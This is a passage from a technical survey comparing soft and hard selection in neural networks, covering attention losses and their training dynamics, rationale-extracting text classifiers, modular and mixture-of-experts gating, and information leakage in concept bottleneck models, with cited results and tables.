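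The three losses are equal when one segment has all the weight. Otherwise the hard loss is never lower than the marginal-likelihood loss, because the average of negative logarithms is at least the negative logarithm of the average.

Computing the soft loss takes one run of the classifier per input, while the hard and marginal-likelihood losses each take one run per segment. For a five-word caption, with one of 196 cells chosen for each word, those two losses would require running the model on 196⁵ combinations, or about 290 billion. Sampling gives an unbiased estimate of the hard loss because that loss is an average, but the marginal-likelihood loss is harder to estimate because it takes the logarithm of a sum. *Latent Alignment and Variational Attention* (2018) reports that training on the exact marginal likelihood can give better results than soft attention, and that models with sampled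 hard attention are much more difficult to train.

### Holding the focus fixed

The focus model and the classifier change together in ordinary training, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. Vashisht and Ramaswamy therefore fixed the weight on the foreground at a value a, divided the remaining 1 − a equally among the background segments, and trained only the classifier.

With the soft loss, the classifier can still identify the label from a blend that is half foreground. The foreground signal is weaker, but the classifier can compensate with larger parameters. The loss can therefore approach zero even when half of the attention weight is on background segments.

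The hard loss doesn't allow this, because the classifier has to label each segment by itself. With weight a it receives the foreground, where its loss can fall to zero. With weight 1 − a it receives background, which says nothing about the label. If all C labels are equally common, the best it can do there is to give each of them a probability of 1/C, at a loss of log C. The hard loss therefore has a floor of

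(1 − a) log C

With 20 classes and a = 0.5, the floor is 0.5 × 3.00, or about 1.50. The same reasoning gives the marginal-likelihood loss a lower floor of −log(a + (1 − a)/C), or about 0.64 here.

| Weight on the foreground (C = 20) | Soft floor | Hard floor | Marginal-likelihood floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 2.85 | 2.33 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.50 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

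A classifier that guesses has a loss of 3.00 in every row. With 20 segments and equal starting weights, a is 0.05, so even a perfect classifier can lower the hard loss by only 0.15. Any further reduction requires better focus. The floors apply to the average loss over all possible data; a large network can get below them on a small training set by memorising it.

Vashisht and Ramaswamy found the same pattern with image segments from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The soft loss eventually went to zero at moderately large values of a, while the other two losses levelled off above zero whenever a was less than 1. The hard loss barely changed at small values of a.

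The floor depends on the assumption that a is the same for every class. If the focus model can treat classes differently, the hard loss can reach zero with the wrong focus. In the earlier example, where one class scored below the background, a hard model could select a background segment whenever that class is present, and its classifier could give that class's label to every background segment. Both parts would be confident and every answer would be right, but a third of the selections would be wrong.

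### How the incentive to focus changes during training

Vashisht and Ramaswamy define the incentive to focus as the rate at which the loss falls when *a* rises and the classifier stays the same. To calculate it exactly, they analyse a simple setting in which the focus model and the classifier are both linear and start with all parameters at zero. Every foreground segment of a class is the same vector. The vectors of different classes are orthogonal to each other and to the background, which averages to zero.

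Their Theorem 1 covers training with a fixed focus. It shows that the classifier's parameters always keep the same pattern and only grow in size, so one number μ describes the whole classifier. Shown the foreground alone, it gives the correct label a probability of

β = exp(μ) / (exp(μ) + C − 1)

With 20 classes, β is 0.05 at μ = 0, about 0.51 at μ = 3 and 0.99 at μ = 8. The theorem gives the speed at which μ grows under each loss:

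soft: a / (exp(aμ) + C − 1)

hard: a / (exp(μ) + C − 1)

marginal likelihood: q / (exp(μ) + C − 1), where q = aβ / (aβ + (1 − a)/C)

The weight q is the posterior probability that the foreground produced the label, much like the posterior that speeds up specialisation in the 1991 mixture. At a = 0.05 and μ = 3, q is already 0.35, whereas the hard loss uses a weight of 0.05, so the classifier learns about seven times as fast as with the hard loss.

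Theorem 2 covers joint training. The focus model also reduces to one number, ν, which is the difference between the foreground's score and the average background score. For all three losses, its growth can be written as

dν/dt = (a(1 − a)/C) × incentive

and the incentives are

soft: μ(C − 1) / (exp(aμ) + C − 1)

hard: log(Cβ)

marginal likelihood: (β − 1/C) / (aβ + (1 − a)/C)

All three incentives are zero at μ = 0, because a better focus doesn't help a classifier that only guesses. The classifier therefore has to learn something from the badly focused input before there is any incentive to improve the focus. The formulas give the following incentives for 20 classes at two illustrative points in training.

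| Stage | Soft | Hard | Marginal likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early (a = 0.05, μ = 3) | 2.83 | 2.33 | 6.34 |
| Late (a = 0.9, μ = 8) | 0.11 | 2.99 | 1.05 |

The soft incentive nearly vanishes once the classifier can predict the correct label from the blend, which can happen well before a reaches 0.9. At a = 0.5 and μ = 15, the classifier gives the correct label a probability of about 99%, and the incentive is only 0.16. The hard incentive grows toward log C as the classifier improves, because moving weight from background to foreground replaces guesses with correct answers. The incentive under the marginal-likelihood loss is the largest early on and remains substantial later.

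In simulations of these equations, the marginal-likelihood loss converged fastest, and the hard loss ended with the largest ν, meaning the most confident focus. All three losses lead to the correct solution in the linear setting, so the theory predicts a slow start for hard attention, but not failure. In the table above, its early disadvantage against soft attention is fairly small. Photographs are probably harder because the classifier must also learn to tell foreground from background, which it doesn't need to learn when the two are at right angles.

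Recent theory has found a similar order of events in soft attention. *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (2026) analyses strings in which one symbol determines the answer. In its proof, the output layer first develops a slight preference for that symbol while the attention is still uniform. The next training step turns this preference into a gap between the attention scores, and the output layer then trains again with the attention fixed. The guaranteed size of the gap is proportional to the product of the first two step sizes, so the attention depends on what the output layer has already learned. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) studies several soft attention units working in parallel on a task with a single informative position, and compares equations for their training with simulations.

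### Hard attention often failed to train

Because the soft and hard losses had opposite strengths, Vashisht and Ramaswamy tried a hybrid method, training a model first with the soft loss and then with the hard one. They compared it with the three pure methods, giving all four the same computing time.

Two of the datasets combine photographs from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, with five or 20 segments per input. In the CIFAR-10 task, the foreground is a car, a plane or a bird, and the background segments come from the other seven classes. HateXplain contains texts that a model must label as hate speech, offensive or normal, and people have marked the words that justify each label. The last dataset is COCO, one of those Xu and colleagues had used for captioning.

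The first table shows the share of cases in which the model both focused on the relevant segment and predicted the correct label. A case counts if the weight on that segment and the probability of that label both exceed 0.8 (0.3 for COCO).

| Rightly focused and classified (%) | Hard | Soft | Hybrid | Marginal likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5 segments | 37.8 | 37.1 | 59.0 | 62.0 |
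| CIFAR-10, 20 segments | 1.9 | 23.8 | 38.2 | 47.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 5 segments | 13.6 | 79.2 | 83.2 | 77.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 segments | 1.7 | 67.0 | 66.8 | 66.5 |
| HateXplain, plain word vectors | 2.7 | 4.6 | 21.6 | 22.6 |
| HateXplain, with self-attention | 23.4 | 9.2 | 24.6 | 19.2 |
| COCO captions | 11.1 | 23.2 | 24.2 | – |

The second table shows accuracy, or BLEU-4 in the case of COCO.

| Accuracy (%) | Hard | Soft | Hybrid | Marginal likelihood |
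|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5 segments | 63.3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 77.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 20 segments | 42.1 | 65.2 | 66.0 | 71.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 5 segments | 46.6 | 83.2 | 80.0 | 79.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 segments | 8.2 | 72.2 | 71.0 | 69.0 |
| HateXplain, plain word vectors | 54.3 | 51.6 | 54.6 | 54.6 |
| HateXplain, with self-attention | 49.8 | 49.6 | 49.0 | 44.7 |
| COCO captions (BLEU-4) | 10.4 | 20.9 | 20.4 | – |

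Hard attention was less interpretable than soft attention in five of the seven rows, and in four of those five it was also far less accurate. With 20 segments from CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 42.1% on a task with three classes, where guessing would give about 33%. When a model has barely learned the task, its selections can't be used to identify the relevant segment, however sharp they are. Both methods had the same computing time, so it's unclear from these figures whether hard attention would have caught up with longer training, as the linear theory suggests it might.

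Soft and hard attention failed in different ways on the five-segment CIFAR-10 task. The soft models gave confident labels but often spread their weights over several segments. The hard models usually put nearly all or almost none of the weight on the foreground, and were less sure of the label. Hard attention was easier to trust where it trained reasonably well. In this task, about 60% of its correct answers came with a confident, correct focus, compared with 49% for soft attention.

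On CIFAR-100 with five segments, however, the figure for soft attention was 95%. A soft model can therefore learn to focus almost perfectly even without pressure to do so. How often it does depends on the data, and the fixed-focus analysis does not explain why.

Starting with soft attention and finishing with hard attention produced a larger share of cases with both the correct focus and the correct class than soft attention alone in six of the seven rows. The two were practically equal in the remaining row, CIFAR-100 with 20 segments, and the gain on COCO was only one point. Accuracy rose in three rows and fell in four, by as much as 3.2 points. Soft attention beat the marginal-likelihood loss on both measures in both CIFAR-100 tasks, although Vashisht and Ramaswamy regard that loss as the best of the three pure methods.

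Hard attention slightly outperformed soft attention in the 2015 captioning work by Xu and colleagues, but in this COCO experiment its BLEU-4 score was only half as high. Vashisht and Ramaswamy point out that the 2015 version was already a hybrid, because it used the soft blend half of the time. This may not fully explain the difference, since the training settings also differed.

The second HateXplain row needs some caution because, in that version, a layer of self-attention mixes information between words before the focus model scores them. The weight on a marked word may therefore reflect other words, which is the problem Jain and Wallace suspected in their reading networks.

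### Classifiers that select words before predicting

Some text classifiers avoid that mixing by making the hard choice on the words themselves. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016), by Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, introduced the design. A selector reads the whole text and marks each word as kept or dropped, and a predictor labels the text from the kept words alone, which are called the rationale. The selector trains without labels showing which words to keep, using the predictor's error and penalties for selecting many words or scattered ones. According to the survey *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing* (2022), the system performed about as well as one that read the full text, while usually keeping at most 30% of it.

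This guarantee is stronger than any that soft attention offers. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for such systems, describes the predictor as basing its output only on the extracted text. Words outside the rationale can affect the label only by changing which words the selector keeps.

Training the selector is difficult. Lei and colleagues used REINFORCE, and *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) notes that its estimates may have high variance because there are so many possible rationales. A text of 100 words has 2¹⁰⁰ possible rationales. Other systems use reparameterised samples or soft relaxations (*Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks*, 2024). Another option is to train the selector and the predictor separately, which *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes as a way to avoid most of the reinforcement learning.

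The selector can undermine the guarantee because it reads the whole text. It can work out the label itself and pass it to the predictor through its choice of words. For example, it could keep "the" in every positive review and "and" in every negative one. The predictor would soon learn this code, and the system would be accurate, but its rationales would not explain its predictions.

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) looked for such behaviour in the original system, using reviews that rated a beer's appearance. Most of these reviews begin with the colour. The selections suggested that the selector used some colour words to signal a positive label and others to signal a negative one. This code also generalised poorly, with an accuracy of 76.4% on held-out reviews, compared with 82.3% for a predictor that read the full text.

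*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) turns this into a formal test. A selector doesn't leak the label if

p(y | selected words, chosen by this selector) = p(y | selected words)

Suppose that "amber" is equally common in positive and negative reviews, so its presence leaves the probability of a positive label at 50%. If the selector keeps "amber" only in positive reviews, its selection raises that probability to 100%. The whole difference comes from the selector's access to the label. *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that explanations computed after a prediction can have a related problem. If the method uses the predicted class to choose which features to show, those features can make that class look more likely than it is.

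A rationale can mislead even when its words are relevant to the label. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes a selector that bases its decision on one passage but passes on a different one, chosen to produce the same decision. In one example, the selector classifies a product review that contains both praise and criticism, then passes on only the word "nice". The predictor does rely on that word, but the rationale does not show that the selector had already weighed the praise against the criticism.

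*FR* (2022) tries to prevent meaningless selections by having the selector and the predictor share an encoder, the part of the network that turns words into vectors. Sharing the encoder makes the two modules less separate.

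## Synthetic tasks with known rules: does end-to-end training find the modules?

With synthetic data, we can check whether a network has divided the work correctly between its modules, as we could with the known foreground segment in the attention task. If each example comes from one of R known rules, a well-specialised network should have one module per rule. *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie, 2022) built a benchmark on this principle. Modular networks often performed well, but it was unclear whether this was because of specialisation or something else, such as easier optimisation.

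### The generator and the four models

The simplest generator draws two numbers, x₁ and x₂, from a bell curve centred on zero and picks one of R equally likely rules. Rule r has its own coefficients:

y = αᵣx₁ + βᵣx₂

A rule with coefficients 1 and 1, for example, adds the two numbers. The network receives x₁, x₂ and a label for the rule, and has to predict y or its sign. Every training example is new, so memorising examples doesn't help. Mittal and colleagues also built generators for attention modules and for recurrent modules, which process a sequence step by step. In the data from these generators, the rule can change from one position to the next.

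They compared four models:

| Model | How it computes the selection weights |
|---|---|
| Single network | No modules and no gate |
| Soft mixture, full gate | From the numbers and the rule label |
| Soft mixture, rule-only gate | From the rule label alone |
| Oracle | Weight 1 for the module assigned to the rule, 0 for the others |

The last three have as many modules as there are rules, and all four have roughly the same number of parameters. Mittal and colleagues prove that, with enough capacity, each model in the table can compute anything the one below it can. So if a soft mixture does worse than the oracle, the likely cause is training, not a limit on what the mixture can represent. The rule-only gate has an especially simple task, matching R labels to R modules.

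### A perfect score with the wrong modules

Both soft mixtures train on the error of the blended output, which couples the modules as in the blend loss of 1991. This error can be zero even when neither module computes either rule. Suppose rule 1 is y = x₁ and rule 2 is y = x₂, but module A computes 2x₁ − x₂ and module B computes 2x₂ − x₁. With weights of 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B, the blend is exactly x₁, and with the weights swapped, it is exactly x₂. If the gate then had to use only the module with the larger weight, the mean squared error would rise to 2, which is twice the error of always answering 0.

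More rules allow more such solutions. Each rule is a point in a plane with coordinates α and β. If the modules are linear, they are points too, and any blend of them lies between them. Three modules could therefore handle 32 rules if their triangle encloses all the rules and the gate learns the right weights for each one. A single module can also handle several rules, because every module receives the rule label as an input.

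### Measuring collapse and specialisation

Because the rules are known, Mittal and colleagues can tabulate how much weight each module receives under each rule. In the pattern below, which resembles one of their illustrations, module 3 is idle and module 4 handles two rules.

| | Module 1 | Module 2 | Module 3 | Module 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
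| Rule 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rule 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

One measure of collapse looks at the least-used module. If p(m) is module m's average weight over all the data, it is

collapse = 1 − R · minₘ p(m)

The first measure is 0 when all modules are used equally and 1 when at least one is idle, as in the table. A second measure accounts for all the underused modules.

For specialisation, Mittal and colleagues use the mutual information I between modules and rules, which measures how much the choice of module reveals about the rule:

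lack of specialisation = 1 − I / log R

The best score here is 0. The table has 1.5 bits of mutual information out of a possible 2, so it scores 0.25. If the gate gave every module a weight of 1/4 under every rule, collapse would be 0 but lack of specialisation would be 1, so the two faults are separate. Modules A and B predict perfectly and score 0 on collapse, but they score about 0.92 on lack of specialisation.

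Two further measures serve as checks. One is the distance between the table and the nearest one-to-one assignment of modules to rules. The other is whether module use changes to match when the rules occur more or less often. All of these measures describe the gate's weights, not what the modules compute.

### Results from about 20,000 models

Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 models, using between 2 and 32 rules, five model sizes, and both versions of the prediction task. For each setting they drew five sets of rules and trained from five random starting points.

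The oracle performed best in most comparisons and learned faster. Its advantage was largest with many rules. With only a few rules, the single network was often about as good as the modular ones, and sometimes better, without any specialisation. The soft mixture with the full gate beat the single network overall, but often only slightly.

The rule-only gate improved performance, so the full gate had evidently been using irrelevant information. The rule-only gate also collapsed less, but it still didn't produce the right modules, as its specialisation was only marginally better than the full gate's and remained far from the oracle's. Both gates collapsed more and specialised less as the number of rules grew. Compared with random weights, training improved specialisation but increased collapse.

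The oracle and the rule-only mixture have the same modules, data and loss, and both have the information needed to choose correctly, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of how rules are assigned to modules. The comparison is good evidence that a correct assignment is useful and that soft mixing tends to miss it. However, it does not show that a learned hard gate would find the assignment, because the experimenters gave the assignment to the only hard gate they tested. Mittal and colleagues leave learned hard gates to future work and ask whether these would specialise better or collapse more. They also used generic training settings and no penalty for uneven use of the modules, so tuning might narrow the gap between the mixture and the oracle.

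A later theoretical study, *On The Specialization of Neural Modules* (2024), likewise found that simple modules used the structure of the data only under the strictest allocation. In one example, a module for the colour red fails to specialise because many red images also contain a Ferrari logo. The module needs training data in which redness is the only consistent pattern.

### Modular Networks: learning a hard choice without its gradient

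Kirsch, Kunze and Barber (2018), in *Modular Networks*, had already trained a hard gate from end to end. At each layer, their gate selects K of M modules and the network runs only those. They treat the selection *a* as a hidden variable and aim to maximise the likelihood

p(y | x) = Σₐ p(a | x) p(y | x, a)

where p(a | x) comes from the gate and p(y | x, a) from the selected modules. This is the same idea as the likelihood loss of 1991, but with one of 15 modules to choose at each of 35 time steps, the sum has about 10⁴¹ terms.

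Kirsch and colleagues therefore use a form of expectation-maximisation, a method that alternates between guessing hidden variables and fitting a model to the guesses. Each training example starts with a random stored selection. In the expectation step, the gate proposes a few new selections (ten in the language experiments) for some of the examples. The algorithm scores each one by p(a | x) p(y | x, a) and stores the best, or keeps the old selection if none is better. In the maximisation step, the selected modules train on their assigned examples, while the gate learns to predict the stored selections. This makes training the gate an ordinary classification task, so no gradient has to pass through the hard choice.

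This method needs no penalty for uneven use, but it needs enough gradient steps between reassignments (15 in the language experiments) to prevent collapse. Kirsch and colleagues report that collapsed networks had a lower likelihood than the others. Collapse was therefore a failure to optimise the objective.

They track training with two entropies, which measure uncertainty. Hₐ is the entropy of the gate's choice for a single input, averaged over inputs, and should be low. H_b is the entropy of the gate's average choice across a batch, and should be high. With two modules, a gate that sends half of the inputs to each with full certainty has Hₐ = 0 and H_b = log 2, or about 0.69. If it sends everything to one module, both are 0, and if it gives the modules equal probability on every input, both are 0.69.

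For a single layer, H_b − Hₐ is the mutual information between inputs and modules. Unlike the measures used by Mittal and colleagues, it doesn't require known rules. But it can't show whether the division makes sense, because a hash function that assigned inputs evenly to modules would get a perfect score.

Kirsch and colleagues did run one test with known rules. The inputs were points from two clusters, and the correct output was the point rotated for one cluster and rescaled for the other. The network had no rule label and had to infer the rule from the point's position. The loss and Hₐ quickly fell to zero, while H_b settled near log 2. Each module had learned one of the two transformations. A learned hard gate can thus find the right modules, at least with two rules. Mittal and colleagues found that learned gates had much more trouble with 32 rules, and Kirsch and colleagues did not test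 that many.

They compared training methods on the Penn Treebank, an English text collection with 0.9 million words of training data. The two alternatives were REINFORCE, with a running-average baseline but no penalty for uneven use, and noisy top-k gating, which adds noise to the scores and blends the modules with the highest totals. The table gives perplexity on test data after 50,000 steps. A perplexity of 230 means the model is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 230 equally likely words, so lower is better.

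| Modules selected | Expectation-maximisation | REINFORCE | Noisy top-k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 236.8 | 240.5 | 338.3 |
| 1 of 15 | 229.7 | 240.8 | 422.6 |
| 3 of 5 | 236.3 | 267.6 | – |
| 3 of 15 | 246.5 | 274.1 | – |

Networks without selection scored 247.4 with one fixed module and 241.3 with three. Selecting one module of 15 by expectation-maximisation therefore beat using three fixed modules, which takes about three times the computation. Noisy top-k gating did much worse than the networks without selection. REINFORCE was competitive when selecting one module but not three, and its training was noisier. Even expectation-maximisation did worse than three fixed modules when selecting three of 15, so the search became harder as the number of possible selections grew. The modules had only eight units each, and the ranking might differ in larger networks.

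Some modules had recognisable roles in the text. For example, one responded to numerals and another to the word "the", which is usually followed by a noun or an adjective. On small photographs, however, modular networks fitted the training data better than an ordinary network but did no better on new images, because the gate overfitted to specific features.

### Recent comparisons of soft and hard gates

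Learning a hard choice can fail even when the modules are correct from the start. *Differentiable Logic Synthesis* (Pavlov, 2026) gave a gate four fixed logic functions to choose from (XOR, AND, OR and IMPLIES). The network had to compute XOR of two inputs in one mode and AND in the other. A soft gate whose temperature fell from 1 to 0.1 reached 100% accuracy within 100 steps. A hard gate trained with straight-through Gumbel-softmax was still at 88.5% after 5,000 steps.

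Pavlov attributes this to the gate committing early to the wrong function. The figure fits that explanation, since a gate that used OR instead of XOR would be right on seven inputs out of eight, or 87.5%. Yet the hard gate had the higher specialisation score, 0.54 compared with 0.06. Pavlov concludes that soft gating is better for exact selection, but the low score suggests that the soft gate was still blending functions. The soft gate's accuracy also depended on the temperature schedule, dropping to 87.3% when the temperature fell over 500 steps instead of 2,000 or more.

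Hard selection did better in a test of whether a network can recover hidden variables. In *Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning*, Gutheil, Hitzginger and Legenstein (2026) used a fixed random network to scramble five variables, each with five categories, into 70 numbers. A second network had to pass all its information through five groups of five units, with exactly one active unit in each group. A linear layer then used the active units to solve 30 tasks that depended on the variables.

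Gutheil and colleagues prove that if such a network solves enough sufficiently different tasks perfectly, each group must represent one variable and each unit one category. They trained the groups with straight-through Gumbel-softmax at a high starting temperature. Three of five runs solved the tasks perfectly, and all three recovered the variables. Softmax groups tended to give outputs in which no unit clearly dominated, and these outputs were not enough to recover the variables.

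The hard groups have 5⁵ = 3,125 possible states, as many as there are combinations of categories, so they have no spare capacity for a different code. Softmax weights vary continuously and can carry much more information. Spare capacity can also cause problems with hard selection. With ten units per group and variables of three to nine categories, four of five runs recovered everything, but in the fifth, one group used its extra units to store part of another group's variable.

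The recovered variables made it possible to learn new tasks from fewer examples. A classifier trained on them with 100 examples scored 0.993 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A classifier trained on the scrambled numbers scored 0.973 with 4,400 examples. But the method needs many tasks that all depend on the same variables. With fewer than 20 tasks, training did not reach a perfect solution.

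### Conditions that help gates specialise

Rastegar (2026), in *Soft-to-Hard Routing in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Models*, bounds the difference between a soft gate at low temperature and a hard one. The total weight on the losing experts is at most (K − 1)exp(−Δ/T), where K is the number of experts, Δ is the gap between the two highest scores and T is the temperature. With 32 experts, a gap of 1 and a temperature of 0.1, this is about 0.0014. The two gates then differ only on inputs near a boundary between experts. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) also finds errors concentrated near the boundary in an example with one correct expert on each side. But lowering the temperature doesn't guarantee that training finds the right modules. Rastegar's proof that a low-temperature soft gate can recover them assumes that the hard version of the problem is already well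 behaved.

Soft gates do specialise under some conditions. *Guided by the Experts* (2025) trained a soft mixture on data from a known mixture that also blended its experts, and each trained expert recovered a different one of the original experts. Blending was correct for those data, whereas each example in the benchmark by Mittal and colleagues follows a single rule.

The order of the data also matters. *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units* (2024) presented tasks in long blocks without indicating which task was active. The gating weights learned to reflect the current task when they adapted quickly and were regularised by a term in the loss. Mittal and colleagues picked a new rule at random for every example, so their data had no such blocks.

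Relaxing a hard gate slightly can help too. *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure* (2025) proves that gradient-based training can match experts to hidden clusters in the data. The gate activates every expert that scores at least zero, because activating only the top-scoring expert would lead to uneven use.

The gate may not reflect the structure of the tasks, even when that structure is known and the experts are useful. *Benchmarking World Models for Continual Learning on Compositional Tasks* (2026) tested networks that predict the results of a robot's actions on tasks built from simpler ones. The gate's weights matched this structure in several series of tasks but not in others. In one series where they didn't match, the experts from the simpler tasks were still useful. Giving all the experts equal weight made performance much worse, so the learned weights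 mattered even where they were hard to interpret.

A network can also develop separate parts for known rules without any gate. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) trained one network on several arithmetic rules with a penalty on the size of its connections, then extracted the part that served each rule. At two settings of the penalty, the combined parts for simpler operations, such as addition, multiplication and squaring, did as well as or better than the full network on a composite rule, without retraining.

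## Concept bottleneck models: what soft concept scores carry besides the concept

In a concept bottleneck model, people assign the modules' roles in advance, whereas the modules in the synthetic tasks had to find their own. A concept predictor takes the input and scores it on each of a list of named concepts, such as "black wings" or "pointed beak". A label predictor then receives only these scores and predicts the label, in this case the species of bird. The label predictor is usually simple, often a single linear layer, so a reader can see how much each concept counts towards each label.

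Every concept is a choice between two options, present and absent. A soft model passes on the predicted probability that the concept is present, for example 0.7, which amounts to a blend of the two options, while a hard model passes on 1 or 0.

The design also lets users correct the model. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that wrongly assigns "two-legged" a probability of 0.9 and predicts that the animal is probably a T-Rex. A user can set "two-legged" to 0, and the label changes to "cat". Users can also supply new information this way, as *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) points out. A radiologist could tell the model that an X-ray shows bone spurs, which would be hard to convey by editing pixels. Such corrections are reliable only if the label predictor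 uses each score solely as information about that concept.

### Training the two networks

Let g be the concept predictor, h the label predictor, x the input, c the true concepts, y the label and L a loss. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, list three ways to train the pair:

independent: minimise L(g(x), c) and L(h(c), y) separately

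sequential: minimise L(g(x), c), then minimise L(h(g(x)), y) with g fixed

joint: minimise L(h(g(x)), y) + λL(g(x), c)

In joint training, a small λ favours correct labels over correct concepts.

Independent training avoids the usual obstacle to hard selection, which is passing a gradient through the hard choice. The training data contain the true concepts, so each network has its own targets. However, someone has to annotate every training example with every concept.

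When a trained hard model is in use, it can round each probability to 0 or 1. Havasi and colleagues instead draw 200 sets of zeros and ones from the predicted probabilities and average the resulting label predictions. A soft model therefore averages before the label predictor, and this kind of hard model averages after it:

soft: h(E[c])

hard: E[h(c)]

Soft and hard attention differ in the same way.

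### Predicting parity from "is a 4" and "is a 5"

Mahinpei and colleagues tested whether soft scores carry information beyond their concepts. The task was to tell odd from even handwritten digits, and the only concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed all 4s and 5s from the training and test data, so both concepts were false for every image. A classifier that knew only the true concepts would have to guess, with 50% accuracy.

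They trained the concept predictor first, without any information about parity. Then they froze it and trained a second network to predict parity from its two probabilities. This network was right on 69% of the test images.

The reason is that a probability also encodes how far the input lies from the decision boundary. Suppose one image gets a score of −4 for "is a 4" and another gets −6. The sigmoid function turns these scores into probabilities of about 0.018 and 0.002. Both mean "not a 4", but the second image looks even less like a 4, which gives some information about which digit it is. In the experiment, the "is a 4" probability had a correlation of −0.72 with position along the direction in which the images varied most. That position alone predicted parity with 86% accuracy.

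In *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) constructed a simpler case with four clusters of points in a plane. The concept is whether a point lies in the upper or the lower half. Each half contains one cluster of each label, so knowing the concept does not help predict the label. If the score is the height of the cluster's centre, the probabilities are as follows.

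| Height | Concept | Soft score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0.12 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.27 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.88 | 1 |

Each cluster has its own soft score, so a flexible label predictor can learn which scores go with which label.

How much extra information soft scores carry depends partly on design choices unrelated to the concepts. In another test by Mahinpei and colleagues, the true concepts predicted the label with 74.5% accuracy, while soft scores without a final sigmoid reached 95.9%. Adding the sigmoid squeezed the scores together and lowered accuracy to 89.5%. Accurate prediction from soft scores therefore isn't good evidence that the concepts themselves are related to the label.

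### Training with one concept missing

Joint training favors concept predictors that pass on extra information. Mahinpei and colleagues generated data from three independent numbers and defined one concept for each, which was true if the number was positive. The label was 1 if at least two numbers were positive. They then trained a joint model with only the first two concepts.

The true values of those two concepts determine the label only when they agree. When they differ, the label depends entirely on the third number, and a model given only these values has to guess. Mahinpei and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. Half of the positives and half of the negatives are undecided, so a quarter of such pairs are ties, which count as half, and the best possible AUC from the true values is 1 − ¼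 × ½ = 0.875. A network trained on the true values reached exactly 0.875, while the joint model reached 0.999.

The information about the missing concept had to come through the two named scores. Each of them predicted the third concept with an AUC of about 0.75. The three concepts were independent, so a pure score would give 0.5. Even when the model had all three concepts, each score predicted the other two with an AUC between 0.63 and 0.67.

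Mahinpei and colleagues also added an unlabelled unit for the missing concept. Its AUC for that concept was 0.4 ± 0.4 across runs, which they interpret as a failure to align with the concept. But a spread that wide requires many values close to 0 or 1. An AUC of 0 means the unit encodes the concept with the sign reversed, so the unit probably learned the concept in many runs. The two named scores still predicted the missing concept with AUCs of 0.68 and 0.69, so the extra unit reduced the mixing but didn't remove it.

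### Defining and measuring leakage

Researchers call this unintended information leakage. Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, define it as the mutual information between the label and the soft concepts ĉ once the hard concepts c are known:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here H is entropy, the remaining uncertainty. In the example with the missing concept, the two true values leave one bit of uncertainty half of the time, so H(y | c) is 0.5 bits. The joint model removed nearly all of that uncertainty, so its scores leaked almost 0.5 bits.

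This quantity is hard to estimate when there are many concepts. Common measures therefore take the concepts one or two at a time and distinguish leakage about the label from leakage about other concepts. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, use a score from 2025 called concept-to-label leakage:

CTLᵢ = max(0, (I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)) / H(y))

It measures how much more a predicted concept reveals about the label than the concept's true value does, as a share of the label's entropy. A model's score is the average over all concepts. A second score, interconcept leakage (ICL), measures how much more two predicted concepts reveal about each other than their true values do.

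*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports both scores for one training run of each of four designs. A concept embedding model computes two vectors from the input for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent". It passes on a blend of the two, weighted by the concept's probability, and this blended vector can hold far more information than a single number.

| Model | Concept-to-label leakage | Interconcept leakage |
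|---|---|---|
| Ordinary soft model | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic model | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based model | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The energy-based model has by far the lowest scores, but only because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts. A low score is therefore a good sign only if the model predicts the label from its concepts.

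Leakage scores computed for one concept at a time can also miss leakage that depends on a combination of concepts. Havasi and colleagues describe an animal classifier with the concepts "fur" and "tail", which don't distinguish cats from dogs. The concept predictor could still give "fur" a slightly higher probability than "tail" for cats and a slightly lower one for dogs. The label predictor could then tell cats from dogs by comparing the two probabilities. If both probabilities also vary a lot for other reasons, either one alone may reveal almost nothing about which animal it is.

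### How leakage affects corrections

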